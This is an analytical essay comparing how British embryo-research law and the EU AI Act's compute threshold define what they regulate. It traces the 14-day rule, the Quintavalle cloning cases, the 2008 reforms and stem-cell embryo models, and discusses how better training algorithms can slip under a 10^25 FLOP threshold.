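# How new techniques slip past legal definitions, and how to design AI compute and capability thresholds

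## How a legal definition can miss a new technique

Many laws define the thing they regulate by how people make it, and these laws can fail when somebody finds another way to make it. The people who drafted British rules on embryo research had in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in mind, in which doctors join an egg and a sperm in the laboratory, and they took fertilisation as the start of an embryo. Biologists have since learned to use stem cells to grow structures that imitate an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk to society at large, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A developer with a better method might train an equally able model with half that many operations, and the presumption would not apply to it.

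Lawmakers cared about embryos and about powerful models. What they wrote down, in both cases, was a way of getting one.

### Embryos and the 14-day rule

At fertilisation, an egg and a sperm unite into a single cell that gives rise to every tissue of the body and the placenta. Stem cells can keep dividing and can also turn into more specialised kinds of cell, and "pluripotent" ones can become any tissue in the body. Biologists grow embryo models from such cells to reproduce some or all of the features of an early embryo. In *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2025), an independent British advisory body, asked whether it is consistent to forbid certain uses of embryos and allow the same uses of models if the two come to resemble each other.

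The 14-day rule limits how long human embryos may be grown in the laboratory. The number first appeared in a 1979 report for the US health department, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but it gained its standing from the 1984 report of the British Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's report describes how the fertilised egg divides repeatedly, becomes a hollow ball, and begins to implant in the womb on about the sixth day. A flat plate of cells forms inside the ball, and on the fourteenth or fifteenth day cells heap up at one end of the plate to form the primitive streak. Sometimes two streaks form, and this is the latest stage at which identical twins can arise. Until then nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one individual or two.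 The committee treated the streak as the start of individual development and set its limit just before it, at 14 days after fertilisation, not counting any time the embryo spends frozen.

Biology did not determine the number. The committee conceded that no stage of development matters more than another, but said that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when early neural development begins. People who thought only pain mattered could argue for a limit a few days before the neural tube starts to close on day 22 or 23, to leave a margin for safety.

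The members also knew that technology might undo their reasoning. The sociologist Sarah Franklin read the committee's papers after their release in 2016. Her *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019) describes a 1983 briefing paper that called the cut-off points then on offer "somewhat arbitrary", because many of them depended on how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, and a breakthrough could overturn that rationale. The primitive streak gave the committee a reason for a limit that would still hold if laboratory culture improved. But the committee recommended a limit for embryos "derived from in vitro fertilisation", counted from the day of fertilisation, so the limit did not cover a structure made without fertilisation and gave no day from which to start counting.

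In 2017, Scientific American's *Ethical Guidelines on Lab-Grown Embryos Beg for Revamping, Scientists Say* reported a related worry from the geneticist George Church and his colleagues at Harvard. They argued that the 14-day rule is based on the assumption that development follows a single path, day after day, but tissue engineers might one day skip the early stages and build an advanced structure directly. Such a structure might never form a primitive streak, so basing the limit on the streak instead of the number of days would not fully solve the problem.

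The long life of the 14-day rule is weak evidence that its drafters chose well. According to Warnock (2017), nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016, when researchers reached 13. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the prohibition at first had "little if any effect" on what scientists could do. Once they could reach the limit, pressure to move it followed, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a new British maximum of 30 days, which would require Parliament to change the law.

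### AI models and the counting of operations

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model while a program adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Most of the arithmetic this requires uses floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate real numbers. A single step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

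Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. People often confuse it with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 53,000 of those chips running for a week, or a thousand running for a year, and somewhat longer in practice because chips fall short of their rated speed.

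Lawmakers are interested in the number because of what researchers call scaling laws. For a given training method, more compute, with data and parameters increased to match, lowers a model's error rate in a fairly regular way, and models with lower error rates tend to be more capable. Practical abilities improve less evenly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

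### What a definition can refer to

A drafter can define a thing by how it is made, by an input, by a property of the finished thing, or by the person or firm responsible for it.

The Warnock committee's phrase "derived from in vitro fertilisation" names a method. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), also names one, "self-supervision at scale" (learning by predicting parts of unlabelled data). The Act introduces the phrase with "including where", so self-supervision is an example, and a model trained another way can still qualify. If it were a requirement, a model trained by a new method would fall outside the Act.

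A legal definition can also refer to inputs, meaning what goes into making something. The committee wanted to criminalise unlicensed cross-species fertilisation "involving human gametes" (human eggs or sperm), so the law would have covered the experiment whatever it produced. A compute threshold also refers to an input, the amount of computation. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, combined two inputs. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Methods and inputs are both part of a thing's history, and a definition by method, in the broad sense, can use either. Such a definition can treat two identical objects differently because their histories differ.

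A definition by property does not depend on how a thing came about. For example, a ban on keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears depends on a feature visible under a microscope, although somebody must still decide what counts as an embryo. In AI, the same article of the Act requires a model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently.

Finally, a law or professional body can apply a rule to particular people or organizations. In 2017 the International Society for Stem Cell Research made acceptance of the 14-day rule a condition of membership. In the United States, the limit bound scientists who took federal money, but a privately funded laboratory could lawfully run the same experiment. Executive Order 14110 similarly required American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check on their customers. A law could also place duties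 on every developer above a certain size, regardless of which model is involved.

Statutes and guidance often combine these. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines identify a general-purpose model by its training compute (10^23 FLOP), its kind of output (text, speech, or images and video made from text) and its competence across tasks, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

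### Proxies and their two errors

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts it, and uses compute as a proxy for capability. A proxy is usually more than one step removed from the underlying concern. Fourteen days stands in for the primitive streak, which stands in for the beginning of an individual. Compute stands in for capability, which stands in for danger, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for danger.

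Any proxy will miss some things that the law should cover. In biology, embryo models could become an example if they come close enough to embryos to deserve the same protection. An example in AI is MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs. When researchers reversed its goal to search for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses the case to show that small specialised models can be dangerous, and no threshold for large general models would cover them.

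A proxy will also cover some things it should not. A definition based on fertilisation includes a fertilised embryo whose inner cluster of cells fails to form, even though that embryo cannot develop further. Similarly, some models that took enormous compute pose little danger. The Commission's guidelines allow for errors in both directions. A model below 10^23 FLOP may still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not, for instance if it only models the weather.

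Lowering the threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more dangerous ones. To reduce both errors, the drafter needs a second piece of information. The American order used the type of training data, which let it set a threshold for biological data a thousand times lower than its general one.

### Why lawmakers use proxies anyway

Warnock defended a crude measure, a limit counted in days, because it was easy to check. Her committee could have set the limit by stage of development, but a scientist on trial might then have argued that the embryo was growing unusually slowly, and every case would have needed an expert investigation. A 14-day limit avoids this because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Parliament did put the primitive streak into the 1990 Act, but, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out in a 2017 paper, the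 term is potentially ambiguous, and the Act resolves the ambiguity by counting days.

A limit counted in days also lets a laboratory stop before an embryo reaches the stage that the law is meant to prevent, whereas checking for a primitive streak requires letting it grow to that stage. Similarly, a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Both limits are easy to enforce, because an inspector can read laboratory records and a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing trade secrets. Training above a high compute threshold costs millions of dollars, so the threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

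These are good reasons for a measurable line, but Warnock's argument concerns only where the line falls once everybody agrees that the thing in the dish is an embryo. It gives no reason to define an embryo by fertilisation, and a lawmaker could keep the count of days while applying it to a wider class of things. It is harder to separate the limit from the definition with a compute threshold, because the same number that gives certainty also largely determines which models the strictest duties cover.

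The committee also looked for a reason for its number that would outlast current laboratory technique, whereas the 10^25 figure is there "to capture the most advanced models", as the European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The most advanced models of one year are ordinary a few years later, so a number chosen on that basis needs regular revision even if nobody tries to get round it.

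### Avoidance and ordinary progress

People may choose a technique that falls outside a law's wording to avoid the law, or because the technique works better. To avoid the law, a developer might stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP, or move computation from training to when the model is used so that the counted total stays low. But an embryologist may use stem cells because donated embryos are scarce, and a developer may adopt a more efficient algorithm because computing is expensive. A useful test is whether the person would have made the same choice without the law.

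Heim and Koessler draw this distinction for AI. They argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model. They class algorithmic improvements, which lower the compute needed for a given ability, as gradual progress rather than circumvention. Their argument holds while the architecture and algorithm stay fixed, but a better algorithm can let a developer drop below the threshold without losing any ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates, now rather old, that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a year and a half, even if no developer were trying to evade the threshold.

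Deliberate avoidance and better methods call for different remedies. To counter avoidance, a legislature can add together training runs that a developer has split up, count steps that a developer might otherwise shift elsewhere, or penalise arrangements whose main purpose is to stay under the threshold. These measures don't reach a developer who falls under the threshold because it found a better method. To cover that case, the legislature can create a duty to revise the threshold or give a regulator power to bring in particular cases. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware among the reasons. Revision does little about a developer determined to stay just below each new threshold. A firm may also adopt an efficient method to save money and welcome the legal consequences,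 so a drafter will usually want both kinds of remedy.

The first challenge to embryo law came from ordinary scientific progress. The Warnock committee admitted that it could not foresee every development and wanted a licensing body to keep new techniques under review. It discussed cloning, but pictured a scientist replacing the nucleus of a fertilised egg with one from an adult. Cell nuclear replacement, the technique that scientists later made work, starts with an unfertilised egg.

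## When courts can stretch a definition to cover a new technique

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* followed the Warnock committee's account of how an embryo begins. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and treated fertilisation as complete once a two-cell zygote (the fertilised egg after its first division) appears. It also counted an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo. Nobody could create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

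Parliament also relied on fertilisation to set the 14-day limit. Under section 3 of the 1990 Act, no licence could allow a laboratory to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appeared, and the law treated the streak as present by the end of 14 days "beginning with the day when the gametes are mixed". The same section banned one kind of cloning, replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which was roughly the technique the committee had pictured.

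### How cell nuclear replacement missed the words

A cell's nucleus holds nearly all its DNA, packed into chromosomes. A human egg and sperm carry 23 chromosomes each, which fertilisation combines into 23 pairs. Cell nuclear replacement produces an embryo with 23 pairs without using sperm. A biologist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, then uses an electric pulse to fuse the egg with an ordinary body cell, which already has all 23 pairs. Chemical signals make the egg develop as if it had been fertilised, and the resulting embryo has the same nuclear DNA as the donor of the body cell.

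Researchers in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way from a mammary gland cell and announced her birth in 1997. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts, according to Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*. They add that British judges and school textbooks were slightly wrong to describe the technique as transplanting only a nucleus, because the whole body cell goes in.

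If somebody did the same with human cells, three provisions of the Act would fail. No sperm would meet an egg, so fertilisation would never be complete. Nobody would mix gametes, so the 14-day limit would have no start date. The nucleus removed would come from an egg, not an embryo, so the ban on cloning would not apply either.

### The litigation

The HFEA declared soon after Dolly that anyone using the technique on human cells would need a licence, and ministers assumed the same. The Pro-Life Alliance, a pressure group that opposed cloning, challenged this view in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. It asked the courts to declare that the Act did not regulate cloned embryos, hoping that Parliament would then be forced to act and would ban cloning outright.

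On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane, in the High Court, agreed with the group that without fertilisation there was no embryo in the Act's sense. According to The Scientist's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*, the ruling removed both the legal basis for cloning embryos for research and the means of stopping anyone from cloning a baby. The government appealed and rushed through an emergency bill, which became the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 and made reproductive cloning a crime. A minister confirmed in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, that the bill had completed its passage on 29 November, two weeks after the judgment. The new Act left the legal position of research on cloned embryos to be decided by the appeal.

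The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002. Lord Phillips read extra words into the definition, so that an embryo's fertilisation had to be complete only "if it is produced by fertilisation". This brought cloned embryos into the definition, but it did not repair the other provisions that depended on gametes. Lord Phillips identified three gaps, and Pattinson and Kind consider two of them important. The 14-day clock still had no starting point for a cloned embryo. And because the Act required consent from the people who provided gametes, a laboratory would not have needed consent from the person whose body cell it was cloning. Lord Phillips thought that the gaps either had no practical importance or could be closed by the HFEA through licence conditions. Pattinson and Kind conclude that cloned embryos had no statutory time limit at all. That may go too far, since the ban on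 keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears does not mention gametes, but cloned embryos certainly had no fixed date, which was the part of the limit an inspector could check.

### The Lords' reasoning

The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously upheld the result in March 2003, but for different reasons. Lord Bingham held that the words about fertilisation were not integral to the definition. They dealt with when the law should start to treat a fertilised egg as an embryo. According to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, he understood Parliament to be protecting live human embryos outside the body, whatever "the manner of their creation".

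The Lords used two tests from an earlier abortion case to justify applying the Act to something its drafters had not foreseen. *Applying Laws Across Time* (Kelly, 2024) describes that case. A 1967 Act made abortion lawful in certain conditions if a doctor terminated the pregnancy. At the time all abortions were surgical. From 1971 hospitals adopted a safer method, in which a drug ran into the patient's vein over 18 to 30 hours. In practice, nurses gave the drug under a doctor's supervision. A bare majority of the Lords held in 1981 that the nurses were acting lawfully, but later courts have used Lord Wilberforce's dissent.

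Lord Wilberforce allowed a court to apply an old statute to new facts if those facts fall within "the same genus of facts" as those for which Parliament made its policy, or if the statute has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending it. How freely a court may do this depends on the kind of statute and on how strict its words are. But courts "cannot fill gaps", and they may not ask what Parliament would have done if it had known of the new facts and then supply the answer themselves.

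The Lords thought cloned embryos passed both tests. A live human embryo is the same kind of organism whether or not a sperm was involved. Parliament had clearly wanted strict control of embryos in the laboratory, and if cloned embryos fell outside the Act, anyone could make them for any purpose, including placing them in an animal. Lord Bingham explained that a court could not apply an Act about dogs to cats, but could apply it to animals that people now regard as dogs and did not when Parliament passed the Act.

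The same judges read the Act's ban on cloning literally. Lord Bingham reasoned that in cell nuclear replacement there is no embryo until the new nucleus is in place, so nobody replaces the nucleus of an embryo. The HFEA could therefore license the technique for research, and the Pro-Life Alliance lost on both points. Pattinson and Kind offer a way to reconcile this narrow reading with the judges' broad reading of the other section, a combination that may look opportunistic. Replacing the nucleus of an existing embryo destroys it, whereas cloning from an unfertilised egg destroys no embryo, so both readings fit a statute meant to protect embryos.

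### The case against the ruling

Kelly thinks the Lords avoided a nightmare, but only by rewriting the statute. He distinguishes this from two easier ways for old words to cover new things. Sometimes the words already fit. The offence of handling stolen goods dates from 1968 and covers laptops because laptops are goods. Sometimes the meaning of the words has grown. In the 1990s the Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 included psychiatric illness, since medicine had come to treat the mind as dependent on the brain. Neither applies to cloning, because nobody suggested that "where fertilisation is complete" had changed its meaning since 1990, and a cloned embryo is unfertilised in any sense of the word.

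Lord Steyn, one of the judges, came close to admitting this. He considered either inserting a phrase, as the Court of Appeal had, or treating the words about fertilisation as merely an illustration. He preferred the second because it "requires no verbal manipulation". Kelly replies that ignoring words changes a statute just as much as adding them. Lord Bingham's reading is more faithful to the text, but it gives the phrase about when fertilisation is complete little effect on timing, because the Act already counted an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo.

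The objection about certainty is practical, because people have to plan by what a statute says, and a court's ruling applies to the past as well as the future. A scientist who relied on the High Court's ruling and cloned a human embryo in December 2001 would have learned a month later that it had been a crime all along. A lawyer could not have predicted the outcome with much confidence either. In the abortion case, the High Court found for the nurses, the Court of Appeal unanimously found against them, and the Lords split.

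*Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a commentary published by the British charity Progress Educational Trust, argues that Lord Bingham was wrong to say that Parliament in 1990 did not know embryos could be made without fertilisation. Scientists already knew of some forms of mammalian cloning, so Parliament could have meant fertilisation as a defining feature. Parliament did have cloning in mind, since it banned one form of it, but that makes it harder to believe that it meant to leave another form entirely free. The 2001 Act, which took two weeks, is a better argument for leaving the matter to Parliament. Parliament could move quickly where nearly everyone agreed, but people disagreed about research cloning. According to Pattinson and Kind, most academic commentators think the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos.

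Lord Bingham answered that if courts read every provision literally, drafters would have to provide for every contingency, and their statutes would be enormously complicated and still miss things. That seems right, but drafters cannot count on courts to stretch a definition. In the *News Corp* case of 2023, a publisher argued that a tax relief for "newspapers", first enacted in 1972, also covered digital editions. The Supreme Court applied the same two tests and unanimously rejected the argument. EU law required a strict reading of tax exemptions, and the judges thought digital editions different enough from print to fall outside the genus.

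### What Parliament changed in 2008

The ruling settled the status of only one technique. By 2007 scientists wanted to put human nuclei into animal eggs. The Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* records that the HFEA could say only that the resulting hybrids "potentially" fell within its remit.

In the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, Parliament rewrote the definition. An embryo is now "a live human embryo", with no condition about fertilisation, and the term includes an egg that is in the process of fertilisation or "undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The 14-day limit runs from "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began". According to the government's explanatory notes, the aim is to cover all live human embryos, however they are created.

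Such wording had been available for years. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, cites a Spanish statute from before Dolly that banned cloning "in any of the variants" and any other procedure capable of producing identical human beings. Pattinson and Kind describe a European protocol on cloning that covers every technique because its ban depends only on the result. It forbids creating a human being who shares "the same nuclear gene set" with another.

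For hybrids, Parliament combined the two approaches. It listed several ways of making a "human admixed embryo", such as mixing human and animal gametes, and ended the list with any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, provided the animal DNA does not predominate. An embryo made by an unlisted method can still fall under that last item, which depends on what the embryo contains.

Parliament also repealed the 2001 Act and replaced it with a rule about pregnancy. Nobody may place an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo", made by fertilising an egg from a woman's ovaries with sperm from a man's testes, with no altered DNA. Ministers may make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The rule still defines embryos by how they are made, but it lists what is allowed. Placing an embryo made by an unforeseen technique in a woman is therefore forbidden until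 Parliament or a minister permits it, whereas under the 1990 wording such an embryo risked being unregulated.

The new definition still has two weaknesses. It defines an embryo as a live human embryo, which is circular and leaves courts to decide what an embryo is. Its clause about "any other process" also covers only processes that start with an egg. Cloning does, but growing a structure from stem cells does not, which is why the status of embryo models remained open. Parliament did let ministers respond to new techniques. Under section 1(6) of the amended 1990 Act, they can make regulations that add new things to the terms "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" and "gametes" when developments in science or medicine make it necessary or desirable, though they cannot add anything containing animal DNA. Unlike a court, ministers can widen the definition without making past work a crime.

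### Could a court stretch a number?

Suppose a developer finds a better algorithm and uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as those the EU's lawmakers had in mind. Could a court read "greater than 10^25" to include that model, as the Lords read "where fertilisation is complete" to include a cloned embryo?

The developer's model surely belongs to the same genus as the models above the threshold. But so do many weaker general-purpose models, and lawmakers chose a number to divide that genus. If resemblance were enough, the number would have no effect. Lord Bingham could also read the words about fertilisation as fixing a time rather than limiting which embryos were covered, whereas "greater than 10^25" can only be read as a limit on which models are covered.

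The test of purpose is not met either, because the AI Act's purpose can be fulfilled without extending the number. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or amend the threshold itself. The 1990 definition came with no such power. Lord Wilberforce also said that a court's freedom depends on how strict the wording is, and it is hard to think of stricter wording than a number.

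The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on interpreting the AI Act, is not bound by British tests, though it also reads legislation in the light of its purpose. I doubt the difference in tests would matter. A court that moved the threshold for one model would have to choose a new number, and it could not derive one from the purpose of regulating powerful models. The Lords never faced that problem, because they had to decide only whether a clone was an embryo. Cloning had made it unclear which event started the 14-day count, but nobody asked them to read 14 days as 16.

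A court has more room to interpret the words around the number. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". A developer might spend 8 × 10^24 operations on a main training run and another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. If the second stage counts as "training", the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, and the presumption applies. A court could reach that result on the ordinary meaning of "training", and the word "cumulative" supports that reading.

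The question is harder when a developer uses a second model to generate training data. The operations that produce the data are arguably "used for" training, but those spent earlier on training the second model are more remote, and "its" suggests that only one model's training counts. Computation spent on answering users' questions after training seems to fall outside the definition, like the cat in Lord Bingham's example. The Commission has issued guidance on what to count, but the guidance does not bind the Court of Justice, so a developer close to the threshold still faces some of the uncertainty that Kelly complains of.

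Open wording of this kind lets a court add together training that a developer has split up or relabelled. But the model in the first example would still fall below the threshold, because its training used 6 × 10^24 operations in total.

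## What embryo models are and which laws cover them

An embryo model starts without an egg, so the clause that the British Parliament wrote in 2008 to cover new techniques does not apply to it. Several laws elsewhere depend on what a structure is or could become, and a regulator needs to know a good deal of biology to apply them.

### How biologists grow a model

Every embryo model begins with pluripotent stem cells, which biologists can get in two ways. They can take the cells from an embryo five or six days old, as James Thomson's group first did with human embryos in 1998. Or they can reprogram ordinary body cells, such as skin cells, into a similar state, as Shinya Yamanaka's group first did in 2006, and so grow a model without using an embryo. Laboratories can buy reprogramming kits online, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models*. A British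 laboratory needs a licence to take stem cells from an embryo and must deposit the resulting cells in a national stem cell bank, but neither rule applies to reprogrammed body cells.

Just before it implants in the womb, an embryo contains three tissues. The epiblast becomes the body, the trophectoderm becomes most of the placenta, and the hypoblast becomes the yolk sac and helps to organise the early body. Pluripotent cells readily turn into body tissues, but biologists have to induce them to form trophectoderm or hypoblast. Some groups use chemicals that activate or block signals between cells. Others switch on genes characteristic of one of those two tissues. Two Chinese groups have returned the cells to something like the state of a newly fertilised egg, from which all three tissues can arise.

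Biologists choose the kinds of cell, the liquid, the timing of each signal and the shape of the container. The cells then self-organise, which means they sort themselves into layers and form cavities without further direction.

Neither researchers nor regulators can always predict what a culture will become from the cells and chemical signals that go into it. According to the University of Michigan's *stem cell model of human embryo produces yolk sac without hypoblasts* (2026), a team confined human stem cells to a small circle and added BMP-4, a signal that normally comes from the layer of cells around the embryo. The cells formed structures like a yolk sac, although the model had none of the hypoblast cells that normally make one.

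### Gastruloids, blastoids and whole-embryo models

Gastruloids imitate one stage of development, gastrulation, in which a flat disc of cells rearranges itself into the layers that form the organs. In humans, gastrulation begins at about day 14, when the primitive streak appears, and takes about a week. The review *Epigenetic blind spots* describes the basic method. A biologist gathers a few hundred embryonic stem cells into a clump and briefly adds a chemical that activates a signal called WNT. Over five days the clump lengthens and forms the beginnings of a trunk. It never forms a head, placenta or yolk sac.

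Blastoids imitate the blastocyst, the hollow ball that an embryo forms at five or six days. This is the last stage at which an embryo transferred to a womb can implant. Biologists made the first mouse blastoids in 2017 and the first human ones in 2021, according to *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan*. One of the 2021 human groups started from pluripotent stem cells. Another, in Australia, was reprogramming skin cells for a different purpose and found blastoids in the dish, which it named iBlastoids. In 2022 a group in Vienna blocked three signalling pathways in stem cells, and more than 70% of the cell clumps became blastoids. These blastoids attached to cells from the lining of the womb once the group had treated those cells with hormones.

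In 2023 several groups tried to model the whole human embryo after implantation. Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had already grown mouse models from pluripotent cells alone to the equivalent of day 8.5, when organs begin to form. For its human models, the group mixed untreated stem cells with others it had treated with chemicals to steer them towards becoming the supporting tissues. Some of the clumps grew to resemble a complete embryo at 13 or 14 days. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group at Cambridge made its supporting tissues by switching on genes.

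Neither method is reliable. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper by people who work in the field, reports that human structures at this stage form infrequently and vary in shape, and describes blastoids and gastruloids as much more robust. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also heard doubts about whether other laboratories could reproduce the human whole-embryo results.

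An embryo model that resembles an embryo in a dish may not develop like one in a womb. In 2023 one group transferred monkey blastoids into female monkeys, and another transferred cattle blastoids into cows. Both detected hormonal signs of early pregnancy, but the blastoids either disintegrated within 20 days or showed no sign of developing further, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The hormones suggest that the outer layer, which would form the placenta, was working to some extent. They are little evidence of whether the inner cells could have formed a body.

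### The results of 2026

In June 2026 a group led by Leqian Yu at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a human embryo model called the disc-Gastruloid, which includes some of the supporting cells that ordinary gastruloids lack. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Build Human Disc-Gastruloid Model to Recreate Early Primitive Streak Formation* (2026) explains that the group first identified the role of each kind of supporting cell. Cells like those of the amnion, the sac around the embryo, push stem cells into gastrulation. Trophoblast cells, which belong to the future placenta, hold the stem cells back, and a kind of supporting mesoderm guides the stem cells' movement. Within 72 hours of growing the cells together, the group saw a groove like a primitive streak.

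The Chinese science journalist 陆 (2026) reported in *世界首个人类胚盘样原肠模型构建成功，为器官再生研究提供了全新平台* that more than 80% of the discs kept developing when the group floated them in liquid. Their main cell types closely resembled those of a human embryo at about 21 days, and they contained early forms of the neural tube and gut. The newspaper report also describes a regular heartbeat, while the Academy more cautiously mentions spontaneous contraction in some of the structures.

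A British laboratory could not lawfully keep an embryo for 21 days. Even if the 14-day limit had applied to this experiment, it would not have restrained it much. The groove appeared on the third day of growing the cells together, so a limit counted from the start of that growth would have allowed another 11 days. This is close to what George Church and his colleagues predicted in 2017, except that they thought an advanced structure might skip the streak altogether.

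Work on animals has gone further. *Continuous modeling of primate embryogenesis from totipotency to early organogenesis* (Du, 2026) describes monkey cells that behave like those of a two- to four-cell embryo. The cells formed blastoids on their own, went through gastrulation and began to form organs.

In October 2026 Sheng Ding's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a mouse model that also runs continuously from a blastocyst-like stage to early organs. The group treated mouse embryonic stem cells with a mixture of small molecules and let them assemble themselves. According to *这项技术，有望让人“复生”？* (2026), in the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊, more than 70% of the clumps looked like three- or four-day-old mouse embryos on day 4. By day 10 only a very few had formed early nerves, gut and blood vessels. On day 12 the group saw hearts with distinct chambers in several of them, about as developed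 as a normal mouse embryo's at day 10.5, roughly halfway through pregnancy. *A complete model of mouse embryogenesis through organogenesis* reports brain regions and a looping heart tube in a model that another laboratory grew from chemically reprogrammed cells.

### What the models lack, and the test nobody can run

No model of any species has become a living animal. Even the blastoid, the most reliable of the more complete models, resembles an embryo less closely than it appears to. Martinez Arias and colleagues note that every kind of human blastoid has too few hypoblast cells. NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026) describes how researchers in Sydney compared four kinds of human blastoid with a map of more than 14,000 cells from real embryos. None matched completely. Two produced all three main cell types, but the others contained many cells that resemble nothing in an embryo, and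 one kind lacked a whole cell type. A method that usually succeeds in forming hollow balls may therefore still fail to produce the right cells inside them.

To find out whether a human embryo model could develop to birth, somebody would have to put it in a womb. The pregnancy might fail in a way that endangers the woman, and a child who was born could be badly damaged. Professional guidelines forbid the experiment. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as the right cell types in the right places, but *Beyond integration* (Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in ordinary embryos, scientists poorly understand which signs predict further development.

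A failed experiment would not settle the matter either, because a model that dies in one laboratory might survive in a better one. Ding told the Chinese business journalist 吴 (2026), in *中国团队Nature发文*, that his group cannot yet tell whether its mouse models stop developing because of the culture conditions, defects in the models themselves, or both.

It is also unclear how much potential would be enough. Luijkx and colleagues distinguish between potential as a possibility, as a probability and as a predisposition. Only about a third of fertilised eggs develop beyond the third week, according to Martinez Arias and colleagues, so a law that required a better-than-even chance of birth would exclude the average fertilised egg. A law that required only a possibility of birth might include a model that nobody has yet managed to keep alive. Holm (2025) concludes in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo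 Models in Implantation Research* that this uncertainty is unavoidable and makes potential a troublesome basis for regulation.

Animal experiments could reduce the uncertainty. Ding argues that models assembled from separate kinds of stem cell skip the blastocyst stage and so cannot implant, whereas his own models pass through that stage and in theory could implant. His ultimate goal is the birth of a healthy mouse. That would make it much harder to dismiss the possibility that a human model could also develop to birth, though it would not prove it.

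### The words that decide

The table gives the main definition in each of six countries and the words on which the status of embryo models depends.

| Country and law | Deciding words | Does it reach embryo models? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended | "a live human embryo", with an extension that begins with "an egg" | Not at present; a more complete model could raise the question again |
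| Australia: Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002, as amended | "any other process that initiates organised development", with the potential to reach the primitive-streak stage | Yes, if the model is "intact", which includes iBlastoids; not gastruloids |
| Canada: Assisted Human Reproduction Act 2004 | "a human organism" after "fertilization or creation" | Uncertain; the method is no obstacle, but the model must be an organism |
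| Switzerland: Reproductive Medicine Act 1998 | An embryo exists from the fusion of the nuclei | No |
| Netherlands: Embryo Act 2002 | "the potential to develop into a human being" | No, as long as nobody can show that potential |
| United States: Dickey-Wicker Amendment | "any organism" that comes from human gametes or diploid cells by "any other means" | Uncertain; it restricts only federal funding |

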